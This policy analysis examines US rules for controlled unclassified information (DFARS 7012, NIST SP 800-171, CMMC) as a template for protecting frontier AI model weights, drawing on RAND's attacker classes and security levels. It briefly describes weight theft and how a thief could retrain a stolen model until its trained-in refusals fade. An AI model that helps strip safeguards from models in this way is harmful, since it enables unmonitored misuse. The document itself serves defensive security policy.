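# Controlled Unclassified Information Rules and CMMC as a Model for Securing AI Labs

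## Background: model weights, contract rules and classes of attacker

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that is created or held by or for the United States government and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires holders to safeguard. Much of it is on the computers of private companies, especially the contractors and subcontractors that design and build equipment for the Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025. A clause in DoD contracts commits these companies to security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. A separate program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is meant to check whether they meet those requirements. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from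 the Washington research center CSIS, the government relied for eight years largely on contractors' own reports of compliance, and on July 13, 2026 DoD suspended the phase of CMMC that would have brought in outside assessors on a wide scale.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Criminals and foreign states would like to copy these too. The security rules for defense contractors are an obvious system to borrow because they have graded levels, have been in use for years, and apply to private firms without making their work classified. Whether borrowing them makes sense depends on whether the government could protect weights as it protects CUI, and against which attackers. It also depends on whether the contractors' experience suggests that anyone can enforce such rules on private firms.

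### What a thief gets

A large language model consists of a fairly small program and an enormous table of numbers, called weights. During training, a lab's computers adjust the weights using huge quantities of text until the model's output is good. The weights then stay fixed, and the program runs the user's text through them to produce an answer. The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a nonprofit research organization in the United States. It puts the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes.

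Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that training GPT-4 alone took thousands of processor-years of computation. The lab also needs data and accumulated know-how. Someone who copies the finished weights skips all of this. The thief still needs processors to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Running it also requires the architecture, the layout the numbers fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

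So a copy of the weights gives away most of the investment, but the know-how for building the next model stays largely with the lab. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats that know-how as a separate target, while noting that weights can reveal some of it. It also reports that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace holds, a stolen model loses value fairly quickly and gives the thief mainly a temporary lead, because rivals who stole nothing can match it with less computation each year.

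Theft also removes most of the safeguards against misuse. Ordinary customers have no access to the weights. They send text to the lab's servers and get text back, so the lab can filter requests, log activity and close accounts. These controls run on the lab's computers and don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has noted that developers who publish their weights openly are likewise less able to monitor use and misuse once people run the model on their own machines. Labs do train some refusals into the model itself, and a stolen copy retains them. But these refusals are encoded in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further until the refusals fade. RAND judged abuse of stolen weights "without restrictions or monitoring" to be "eminently feasible."

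A lab cannot take back model weights once they have leaked. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

The defender has some advantages. A file of several terabytes is slow to move out and comparatively easy to notice, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture. Most work on a model only requires sending it queries, so few people need to read the weights directly, and a lab can put the file behind an interface that makes copying difficult. But the weights have to be where the model runs, and a commercial model runs around the clock on machines that customers reach over the internet. Copies are also used in research and internal work, and sometimes kept on a customer's premises. In a talk called *Security*, one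 of the people behind a later standard for labs said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

### The middle tier

US government information falls into three broad grades. The lowest, officially called "uncontrolled unclassified information," is everything that no law or policy singles out for protection. People loosely call it public, though some of it is unpublished. The highest is classified information, which agencies must mark and protect under an executive order on national security or under the Atomic Energy Act. It is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that disclosure could do. According to ISI Defense, a compliance vendor, classified work often requires secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and it has its own operating manual for industry.

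CUI lies between the two, hence the name "middle tier," which describes how much protection the information gets and has no legal standing. DCSA, the DoD agency for industrial security, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that CUI is not a classification, and that officials "designate" information as CUI rather than "classify" it. Because CUI is not classified, a company can generally hold it in ordinary offices, with staff who have no clearance, provided that it secures its network and controls who gets in. That is a big part of the appeal for AI labs, which hire internationally and sell to the public.

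Federal contract information (FCI) complicates the lower border of the three-part scheme. FCI is non-public information that the government provides to a contractor, or that a contractor generates for the government, under a contract. *Buckle up, this is a long one…* (2020), a post by ISOO, the National Archives office that runs the CUI program, explains that all CUI in a contractor's possession is FCI, but not all FCI is CUI. FCI that is not also CUI needs only basic protection. According to Summit 7's *Why the RFO Ended DFARS 7019 and 7020*, a vendor's guide to recent changes, that means meeting 15 requirements in a clause that the government renumbered from 52.204-21 to 52.240-93 in 2026.

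### How a contract clause binds a firm

The federal CUI rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) as *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), applies directly to executive branch agencies. It reaches private companies only "indirectly," through agreements that agencies sign with them, so holding CUI does not by itself bind a company to the rule. ISOO's *Transitioning to CUI* accordingly advised contractors not to apply the program's requirements or markings until a contract or agreement directed them to.

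The rules therefore bind a company through procurement, when it signs a contract that contains them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchasing across the government, and DoD adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Both prescribe standard clauses that contracting officers, who sign for the government, must insert in specified kinds of contract. The main clause for sensitive defense information is 252.204-7012, or DFARS 7012 for short. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a page from a defense-industry body for sharing threat information, the clause is required in every DoD contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf items.

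The clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires a contractor to provide "adequate security" on every system of its own that handles covered defense information, which includes CUI tied to the contract. Most such systems must at least meet the requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171. The contractor must report a cyber incident to DoD within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give DoD access for forensic analysis on request. If it keeps the information with an outside cloud provider, it must make sure that the provider meets an equivalent federal baseline. A legal note on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary, warns companies not to rely solely on DoD or on labels, and to work out for themselves which data fall under the clause and where those data are.

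A contractor must copy the clause, changing only the names of the parties, into any subcontract that involves covered defense information or operationally critical support, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. A machine shop three tiers down can therefore have to meet DoD security requirements without ever having dealt with DoD. CSIS found that large contractors have increasingly imposed CMMC requirements meant for holders of CUI even on small suppliers whose current work involves none, because the contractors cannot rule out having to share some later.

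If a company breaks the promise, the buyer may withhold payment, decline to renew the contract or terminate it. The CUI rule also requires agreements to include a warning that misuse of the information is subject to penalties under applicable laws. The False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false claims for government money, can also apply to a company that bills DoD while misrepresenting its security, and it lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf.

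DFARS 7012 binds companies through contracts, so a lab with no DoD contract or subcontract has no duties under it, however dangerous its models are. Even a lab with such a contract has security duties under the clause only for systems that handle covered defense information. If the lab sells DoD a chatbot and keeps DoD's documents on one network, the clause covers that network. It does not cover a separate cluster where the lab trains its next model, unless that cluster also has covered information on it.

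When an agency imposes obligations through contracts, it can also remove them by changing the contracts. In July 2026 the Pentagon memorandum *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) ordered contracting officers to depart from the codified regulations and remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing solicitations and contracts. They were to modify existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change. DFARS 7012 and its requirement to meet SP 800-171 stayed in force.

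### RAND's attackers and security levels

DFARS 7012 defines adequate security as protection commensurate with the probability and consequences of loss, but does not specify which attackers that protection should stop. RAND's 2024 study started with the attackers, sorting hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity," OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. Later work on securing labs has mostly kept these terms.

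**RAND's attacker classes and security levels, as first published in 2024**

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Level | Definition of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own attack tools | SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
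| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations of this kind |
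| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

Attacker budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The wording of the security levels also weakens at the top, from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart." Disgruntled researchers and ransomware gangs have little in common, but RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

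To make the definitions usable by a security team, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. With the experts' help, RAND scored each method's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. It assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it was meant to stop, then made adjustments after further rounds of consultation. The resulting benchmarks are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL5 also requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, which is well outside the middle tier. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community.

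The definitions are more settled than the lists of measures. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In defense contracting, an assessor can go through SP 800-171 item by item and record which items a company meets. Nobody can check in the same way whether a system would withstand 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, so any rule requiring a lab to reach SL4 would still need a list of measures, or a very good team of test attackers, as a proxy.

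Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later built a parallel set of levels for algorithmic know-how, keeping the same five attacker classes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose first version was published in May, is a security standard for AI data centers aimed at the top level. RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes a measure from the defense contractors' rules, SP 800-171 or an equivalent.

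## 2010 to 2017: defining CUI and writing its protection into contracts

Before 2010, federal agencies used their own labels for unclassified information they wanted to control. These included "sensitive but unclassified," "for official use only," and, according to Steven Aftergood of the government secrecy newsletter Secrecy News, over a hundred others. According to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*, some labels were based on legislation or regulation, while agencies had invented others because they saw a need. Many labels had no clear public definition, so an official who received a document from another agency could not always tell what its label required.

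On November 4, 2010, President Obama signed Executive Order 13556 to replace these labels with one program. In the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), he blamed an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" of agency policies for uneven protection and for hindering legitimate sharing. A 2008 presidential memorandum had already applied the term to the Information Sharing Environment (ISE), the arrangements through which agencies exchanged terrorism-related information. An archived government page, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Expanded Beyond the ISE*, describes the 2010 order as extending the term to the whole executive branch.

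The order put the National Archives in charge. It gave agencies 180 days to review every label they used and to propose categories of CUI, each with a definition and a basis in law, regulation or government-wide policy. Agencies were not to designate information as CUI if there was "significant doubt" about whether it should be.

Progress was slow. The National Coalition for History reported that the Archives opened a public registry of categories on November 4, 2011, but the detailed rule, 32 CFR Part 2002, followed only in September 2016. In January 2017 the Department of Energy's web page *Controlled Unclassified Information and E.O. 13556* still listed the department's old "Official Use Only" label as current and gave no timetable for the new policies.

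### What counts as CUI

Under the 2016 rule, as the eCFR reproduces it, information must meet two conditions to be CUI. First, the government must create or possess it, or someone else must do so for the government or on its behalf. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit agencies to control how people protect or share it. A statute that only exempts a kind of record from disclosure satisfies the second condition. An agency head's general discretion does not, and neither does an agency's own risk assessment, so an official cannot make a document CUI just because they think it is dangerous.

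The definition excludes information that a private організation keeps in its own systems, if the information did not come from an executive agency or someone acting for one and nobody created or possessed it for an agency. If a company designs a valve with its own money and keeps the design on its own server, the design is not CUI, even if it would be valuable to a foreign navy. If the company sends a copy to an agency, that copy may well become CUI, because the 2010 order was meant to protect proprietary business information, among other things. The company's original stays outside the program. This exclusion makes it difficult to apply the program to weights that a lab trained for its own purposes.

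The CUI Registry is the National Archives' public list of approved categories, with the legal authority and the markings for each. Agencies may not use any others. The registry also shows which of two kinds of control applies:

- **CUI Basic** is the default. The underlying law calls for protection but does not specify how to provide it, so holders follow the uniform controls in the 2016 rule.
- **CUI Specified** is information for which the underlying law sets out particular controls. These may be stricter than the Basic ones or simply different, and the Basic controls fill any gaps.

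CUI Specified is therefore not a higher security grade, although the name makes it sound like one.

For Basic information, the government's own systems must provide at least "moderate" confidentiality, the middle of three federal grades. An agency that sends such information to a company can require stronger protection only through an agreement. Under the rule, systems that a company runs on an agency's behalf must meet the agency's own standards. Agencies may not treat the company's other systems as government computers, and must generally use NIST's SP 800-171 for them instead.

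### Designation, access and decontrol

An authorized holder, meaning a person or organization permitted to designate or handle CUI, designates an item as CUI by determining that it belongs to a category in the registry. The designating agency decides whether the item qualifies and marks it. Every page of a marked document carries a banner reading "CUI" or "CONTROLLED," with the category added if the information is CUI Specified, and the first page identifies the designating agency. The rule encourages agencies to mark individual paragraphs too, but does not require it.

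Access to CUI requires a "lawful Government purpose," meaning any activity that the US government authorizes or recognizes as within its legal authority or that of a body such as a state police force. The test is deliberately loose, and agencies are supposed to share CUI with anyone who meets it unless a law or an approved restriction prevents them. Only the designating agency may add limits on who can receive the information, and it must choose them from the registry. A contractor that wants to restrict a document further must ask the agency's permission.

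Agencies should end control as soon as practicable once information no longer needs it. Control can lapse automatically, for example on a date printed on the document or when the agency releases the information to the public. A holder can also ask the agency to lift it. Publishing information after control is lifted requires a separate decision. Leaked information remains controlled, and the rule forbids agencies from lifting control to hide an unauthorized disclosure.

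### From an engineer's screen to a machine shop

Suppose DoD hires a large contractor to design landing gear, and an engineer there draws a bracket for it. The engineer creates the drawing for the government, so the exclusion for private information does not apply. DoD's acquisition rules on *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* list engineering drawings as an example of technical information. If the drawing has a military use and DoD restricts the distribution of such drawings, it is "controlled technical information" and therefore CUI. The contractor adds the banner and the name of the responsible DoD office to the drawing, as its contract requires.

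The contractor then orders the bracket from a machine shop. The contractor first has to determine whether the information the shop needs is still sensitive, and can ask the contracting officer if it is unsure. A dimensioned drawing of the part almost certainly is sensitive, so the contractor copies DFARS 7012 into the subcontract, checks that the shop understands the basics of handling CUI, and sends the drawing by a method that meets the safeguarding rules. The shop has a lawful government purpose for receiving the drawing because it is making the part for DoD.

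Once the file is on the shop's server, the clause applies to that server. A programmer at the shop may convert the drawing into instructions for a milling machine. The CUI rule treats restating CUI in a new document as "re-use," so the milling file probably needs protection too, even though nobody at DoD has seen or marked it. If the shop backs up its files to an online storage service, the clause's cloud requirements also apply. These duties last until DoD lifts control of the drawing, which could be long after the shop has delivered the brackets.

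### What DFARS 7012 requires

*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the clause that now applies to the shop, defines "covered defense information" as controlled technical information, or other information in the registry's categories, that meets one of two conditions. The first is that DoD marked it or otherwise identified it in the contract, and provided it to the contractor. The second, which doesn't mention marking, is that the contractor collected, developed, received, transmitted, used or stored it in support of the contract.

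Paragraph (b), on "adequate security," required contractors to implement SP 800-171 "as soon as practical, but not later than December 31, 2017." Companies that won contracts before October 2017 had 30 days from the award to tell DoD's chief information officer which requirements they had not yet met. A contractor could also ask to depart from a requirement, and did not have to implement it if the chief information officer's office ruled that it did not apply or that an alternative was equally effective. The clause originally required the version of SP 800-171 in effect when DoD invited bids, but DoD later fixed the version at Revision 2 through the deviation described in ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*.

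A contractor must go beyond SP 800-171 when it reasonably determines that its circumstances may call for further measures. The baseline for outside cloud providers is the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. The contractor must also ensure that its provider complies with the clause's paragraphs on incidents, so that an investigation can extend to the provider.

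Those paragraphs, (c) to (g), start from a broad definition of a "cyber incident" as any action through computer networks that compromises a system or its information, or has an actual or potentially adverse effect on them. This includes incidents in which no theft has been proven, but not an employee walking out with a paper drawing. After discovering an incident that affects a covered system or its information, the contractor must look for signs of compromise on the affected computers and accounts, and on other parts of its network that the intruder may have reached. The 72-hour reporting limit runs from discovery, so it never starts for an intrusion the company doesn't notice.

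A company needs a DoD-approved digital certificate to file the report. If it isolates malicious software, it sends a sample to the DoD Cyber Crime Center. The duty to keep images of affected systems for 90 days also covers recorded network traffic. That period gives DoD time to request or decline the material, which it can use to assess what the attacker obtained.

Paragraphs (h) to (j) limit what DoD can do with the information it receives when a company reports a breach. DoD must protect the company's trade secrets and other proprietary material from unauthorized release, but it may share information with other potential victims, law enforcement, counterintelligence bodies and certain support contractors.

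The last part of the clause covers subcontractors, including those that supply commercial products or services. A subcontractor reports incidents directly to DoD and gives the company above it only the report number. It therefore doesn't have to describe its security failures to its customer, though the customer still learns that an incident occurred.

DFARS 7012 set a 2017 deadline for compliance but did not include routine inspections. A contractor could sign the contract, miss the deadline and keep handling covered information without an outside check of its network, unless an incident or dispute prompted one.

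### Unmarked information

Contractors have complained for years that they cannot tell which information they must protect. The law firm Mayer Brown describes ambiguous marking and inconsistent agency guidance in *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026), an anonymous industry source says that many contractors do not know exactly what CUI is "despite their best efforts" and that agencies do not always mark it clearly. In a June 2026 commentary, *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, Kyzer treats the question of who is responsible for identifying protected information as open.

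These accounts come from contractors, their lawyers and a commentator, and none includes a count of mismarked documents. But the rules make the complaint plausible. Under the 2016 rule, a holder must protect information that qualifies as CUI even if it is unmarked. DFARS 7012 likewise covers information that a contractor develops for the contract, whether or not anyone has labeled it. If an agency employee leaves the banner off a CUI drawing, the company that receives it still has to work out that it is CUI.

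A company unsure which information is CUI may treat everything from DoD as CUI, but then it may have to bring its email, its file servers and much of its staff under SP 800-171, at considerable expense. If it protects only marked files, it may leave covered information on an unprotected system and break its contract without realizing it. Under the 2010 order, agencies were not to designate information as CUI if there was significant doubt about whether they should, but a contractor has good reason to treat doubtful information as CUI because the penalties for guessing wrong fall mostly on the contractor.

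### The government-wide rule

The CUI program was meant to end inconsistent labeling across agencies, but contract terms still varied because the 2016 rule left agencies to put CUI requirements into their own contracts, as DoD did with DFARS 7012. The Department of Homeland Security proposed its contract rule in January 2017 and finished it in June 2023, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DHS Releases Final Rule on Safeguarding CUI After Six Year Wait* (2023). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, issued its own guide for contractors' systems, according to a legal note on JD Supra, *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems* (2026).

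In January 2025, DoD, GSA and NASA proposed a common rule for the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Federal Register notice, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), included a standard form that agencies would use to tell contractors which CUI they must safeguard. The FAR Council, the interagency group that writes the regulation, published a revised version on June 23, 2026, as part of a broader rewrite of federal purchasing rules. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026) lists July 23 as the deadline for contractors' comments.

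**Main changes between the two proposals, as Mayer Brown describes them**

| Subject | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a CUI incident | 8 hours from discovery | 72 hours from discovery |
| Suspected incidents | Contractors report them | The definition omits them |
| Unmarked or mismarked CUI | Contractors report it within 8 hours | Contractors report it within 72 hours |
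| Incident at a subcontractor | Subcontractor tells the company above it | Subcontractor reports to the government and notifies the contracting officer and the company above it |
| Contractor's liability for incidents | Express language | No such language |
| Training | One prescribed approach | Contractors adapt it to their staff |

The FAR Council also deleted a separate clause on identifying and reporting information that might be CUI, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

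The form would help with the marking problem because an official would have to identify the expected CUI before the work starts. It would also specify where the contractor will hold the information, who has to mark it, and whether the stricter SP 800-172 applies. But officials can list only the CUI they foresee. A contractor that finds what appears to be unmarked CUI would have to notify the agency and treat the information as CUI until the contracting officer decides whether it is.

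The proposal resembles DFARS 7012 in most other respects, including the cloud baseline and the 90-day preservation of images. However, it requires Revision 3 of SP 800-171, while DoD still enforces Revision 2, so a company that sells to both DoD and a civilian agency might have to satisfy two versions of the same standard. Mayer Brown also notes an exemption for computers that serve only as a screen, keyboard and mouse for a remote desktop, provided that no CUI is stored or processed on them. This would let a company keep its CUI in one protected environment without securing every laptop to the same degree.

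Industry groups were still unhappy with the reporting terms. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, Starks wrote, and the Chamber of Commerce wanted a single place to send reports. Thirty days would be hard to defend if the aim is to catch an intruder who is still in the network. The Chamber has a better case, because incidents on civilian and defense contracts go to separate portals, according to Mayer Brown.

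The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) estimates the paperwork at about 214,000 hours a year across 19,894 respondents, or just under 11 hours each. The estimate covers the entire revised part of the regulation, including bans on certain foreign equipment, but excludes the much larger cost of securing a network.

As proposed, the rule would extend CUI requirements to civilian contracts for commercial products and services, except off-the-shelf items. An AI company that provides a commercial service to a civilian agency would have to protect any CUI it handles under the contract, even if it had no DoD business. The rule was still pending as of October 7, 2026. Procurement lawyers told Starks that it could come out by the end of the year and would probably be final before President Trump's term ends.

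## 2015 to 2026: the NIST requirements for ordinary and advanced attackers

How demanding DFARS 7012 is depends largely on SP 800-171, the set of requirements it refers to. NIST (2015) published the first edition in June 2015. DoD enforces Revision 2, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2020), which came out in February 2020 and includes updates from January 2021. DoD does not yet enforce the newer Revision 3. SP 800-172, a 2021 supplement, adds requirements for contractors whose work may attract an advanced persistent threat, meaning a skilled, well-funded attacker, usually a state, that pursues a target over a long period.

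### How NIST derived the requirements

NIST already had a catalog, SP 800-53, of security measures, or "controls," for the government's own computers. It includes ready-made selections of controls, called baselines, for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high harm. The CUI rule requires at least moderate protection for confidentiality, so NIST started from the moderate baseline. It also drew on a shorter federal standard, FIPS 200, according to *NIST Special Publication 800-171 Revision 1*, as reposted by the vendor Petronella Technology Group. Revision 2 calls the broad requirements from FIPS 200 "basic" and the more specific ones from the catalog "derived."

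NIST then removed a control from the baseline if any of the following applied:

- The control is mainly the federal government's responsibility.
- It does not directly protect confidentiality.
- NIST expected companies to have it in place already, without the government specifying it.

*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), the text of Revision 3, attributes the focus on confidentiality to the CUI rule, which is mainly about who may see information. It adds that the requirements also give some protection against tampering, because many of the same mechanisms prevent it.

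Availability, meaning that people can get to information and systems when they need them, gets much less attention, so NIST left out the catalog's family of controls on contingency planning. Revision 3 includes two of that family's controls on backups, but only to keep the backup copies from leaking. If a fire destroys a machine shop's only server and a month of DoD work on it, the shop may not have broken any requirement.

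NIST also left out controls that it presumed companies already had, which is harder to defend. ComplianceForge's *Non-Federal Organization (NFO) Controls*, a page from a compliance vendor, counts 61 of them in an appendix to Revision 2. They include basic management practices such as having written security policies and procedures. Large defense contractors probably have these, but a machine shop with a dozen employees may not.

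ComplianceForge argues that a company that ignores the 61 controls could pass a CMMC assessment and still violate DFARS 7012. That seems to go too far, because NIST describes the controls in the appendix as "deemed out of scope for the security requirements," wording that ComplianceForge reproduces on another page. But NIST also wrote that the strength of a company's security program depends on how far it implements these controls, and that leaving them out was not an endorsement of eliminating them. An assessor who checks only the listed requirements could therefore pass a company with a weak security program.

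### What Revision 2 requires

Revision 2 has 110 requirements in 14 families. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) also gives the total as 110. Most requirements are a single sentence. Some families, including training, personnel security and physical protection, deal largely with people and premises. Others cover the setup, maintenance and monitoring of computers.

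The access control family requires a company to restrict its system to authorized users, programs acting for them, and authorized devices. Each user may perform only the functions the company has approved for them. The company must also divide sensitive duties among several people, so that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice to do serious damage. An assessor can check the first requirement by comparing the list of active accounts with records of employees who recently left.

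The requirements include multifactor authentication, which means proving identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a physical key. Administrators and other users with special privileges need it whenever they log in. Ordinary users need it only when they log in over a network, so an employee sitting at a computer can open a local account on it with just a password. Other requirements in the same family cover password complexity, reuse and storage.

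Encryption that a company uses to keep CUI confidential must be "FIPS-validated," which means that a laboratory has tested the particular cryptographic module (the hardware or software that does the encrypting) against a federal standard. A strong, widely trusted cipher in an untested product does not meet the requirement.

Audit logs record what happens on a system, such as logins, opened files and changed settings. A company must keep enough of them to investigate unauthorized activity and trace actions to individual users. The logs are also evidence for many other requirements, because an assessor can use them to check whether the company followed a rule on days when no assessor was there.

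The company needs a working incident response capability that covers preparation, detection, analysis, containment, recovery and what users should do. It must track and document incidents, report them to the right people inside and outside the company, and test its response. Revision 2 does not require a dedicated security team or overnight staff. A small company could give the job to its IT manager and an outside consultant, though they might take a long time to notice a careful intruder.

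### The system security plan

One of the 110 requirements is to write a system security plan and keep it up to date. The plan describes the protected system's boundaries, operating environment, and connections to other systems, and explains how the company meets or intends to meet each requirement. NIST prescribes no format for it.

Both the company and its assessor depend on this plan. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2018), NIST's guide for assessors, uses the plan to determine what an assessment should cover. If the plan lists a requirement as not applicable, for example because the system has no wireless network, the assessor does not assess that requirement. An assessor who trusts the plan may never look at a server that the company left out by mistake.

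A company can also use the plan to legitimately reduce its costs. The requirements apply only to components that process, store or transmit CUI, and to those that protect such components. Ross and Pillitteri describe how a company can put its CUI in a separate security domain, behind firewalls or on physically separate equipment, and apply the requirements only there. The machine shop could keep DoD drawings on one server and two workstations and exclude its payroll system. This works only if the drawings stay in the protected domain, and an employee who emails one to an ordinary office account has moved CUI out of it.

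### How an assessor tests a requirement

The 2018 guide breaks the requirements into statements that an assessor can judge true or false. People in the industry call these assessment objectives, and the assessment firm A-LIGN puts the total at 320, or about three per requirement. An assessor can examine documents and settings, interview staff, or test a mechanism by using it and watching what happens.

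Requirement 3.1.3 reads: "Control the flow of CUI in accordance with approved authorizations." The guide divides it into five objectives. To test them at the machine shop that received the bracket drawing, an assessor might proceed as follows:

1. **The company has defined its policies for controlling the flow of information.** The assessor reads the policy, which might allow drawings to move from the customer's portal to the protected server and from there to the milling machine.
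2. **It has defined the methods and mechanisms that enforce the policies.** The shop might use a firewall and block certain email attachments. The assessor checks that the security plan describes both.
3. **It has identified the permitted sources and destinations.** The assessor looks for a list of the computers, people and outside networks that may send or receive CUI, and asks the administrator whether the list is complete.
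4. **It has defined the authorizations.** The assessor looks for a record of which transfers the company has approved.
5. **It enforces the approved authorizations.** The assessor inspects the firewall's settings and logs, then has an employee try to send a harmless test file from the protected server to an outside address. The transfer should fail.

Only the last objective requires the controls to work. A company could meet the first four with good paperwork and still have a firewall that lets all traffic through. Other requirements put more weight on practice. For multifactor authentication, three of the four objectives each require the company to have implemented it for a particular kind of login.

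For each objective, the assessor records "satisfied" or "other than satisfied." The second result may mean that the control failed or that the assessor lacked the information to decide. The guide does not specify how many methods to use or how much evidence is enough, and it allows companies, outside firms or the government to carry out assessments. Two assessors could both cite the guide even if one only read the firewall policy and the other spent a day trying to get around the firewall. DoD later added a scoring system for the 110 requirements, but the reliability of a score still depends on the assessment.

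### Revision 3 and its blanks

NIST (2024) issued Revision 3 on May 14, 2024, with a new assessment guide. NIST mainly aimed to bring the requirements closer to the current edition of the federal catalog.

**SP 800-171, Revisions 2 and 3**

| | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2020, updated January 2021 | May 2024 |
| Requirements | 110 | 97 |
| Families | 14 | 17 |
| Statements for an assessor to check | 320 | 422 |
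| Organization-defined parameters | None | 49 |
| Status for defense contractors | In force | Not yet in force |

The new families are planning, system and services acquisition, and supply chain risk management. NIST also no longer omits controls on the presumption that companies already have them in place. For example, it now requires companies to write security policies.

Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained* and Summit 7's *7 Things to Know About SP 800-171 Revision 3* both count 97 requirements in Revision 3, fewer than in Revision 2. Summit 7 also counts 422 statements to check, about a third more than under Revision 2, so the lower total does not mean less work. NIST combined some requirements and made others more specific. For example, disabling inactive accounts is a separate requirement in Revision 2 but one item in a long requirement on managing accounts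 in Revision 3. GovWin's *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, a market analysis, classifies 46 of the changes as significant.

Organization-defined parameters are blanks in the text that an agency or a company fills in, such as a number of days or a list of job roles. Revision 2 requires companies to disable accounts "after a defined period of inactivity" but lets them choose the period. A company could pick two years, and an assessor could check only whether it had set a period and kept to it. Under Revision 3, an agency can set the period. If the agency doesn't, the company must, because NIST does not supply values. The account management requirement alone has six blanks.

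Companies worried that different agencies would fill the blanks in different ways. *NIST Releases Final Version of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that NIST published drafts in May and November 2023. According to the alert, NIST cut the parameters to 34 in the second draft, seemingly in response to these concerns, then restored 15 in the final version. The final version also dropped the word "periodically," which Revision 2 used to say how often companies had to do certain things.

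The change to the encryption requirement shows how much now depends on the agency. Revision 3 leaves the permitted types of cryptography blank for the agency to fill in. It recommends FIPS-validated products, but only in a discussion section that NIST calls informative, not binding. The rule is about as strict as before if the agency fills in "FIPS-validated," but it could be much looser if the agency leaves the decision to the company.

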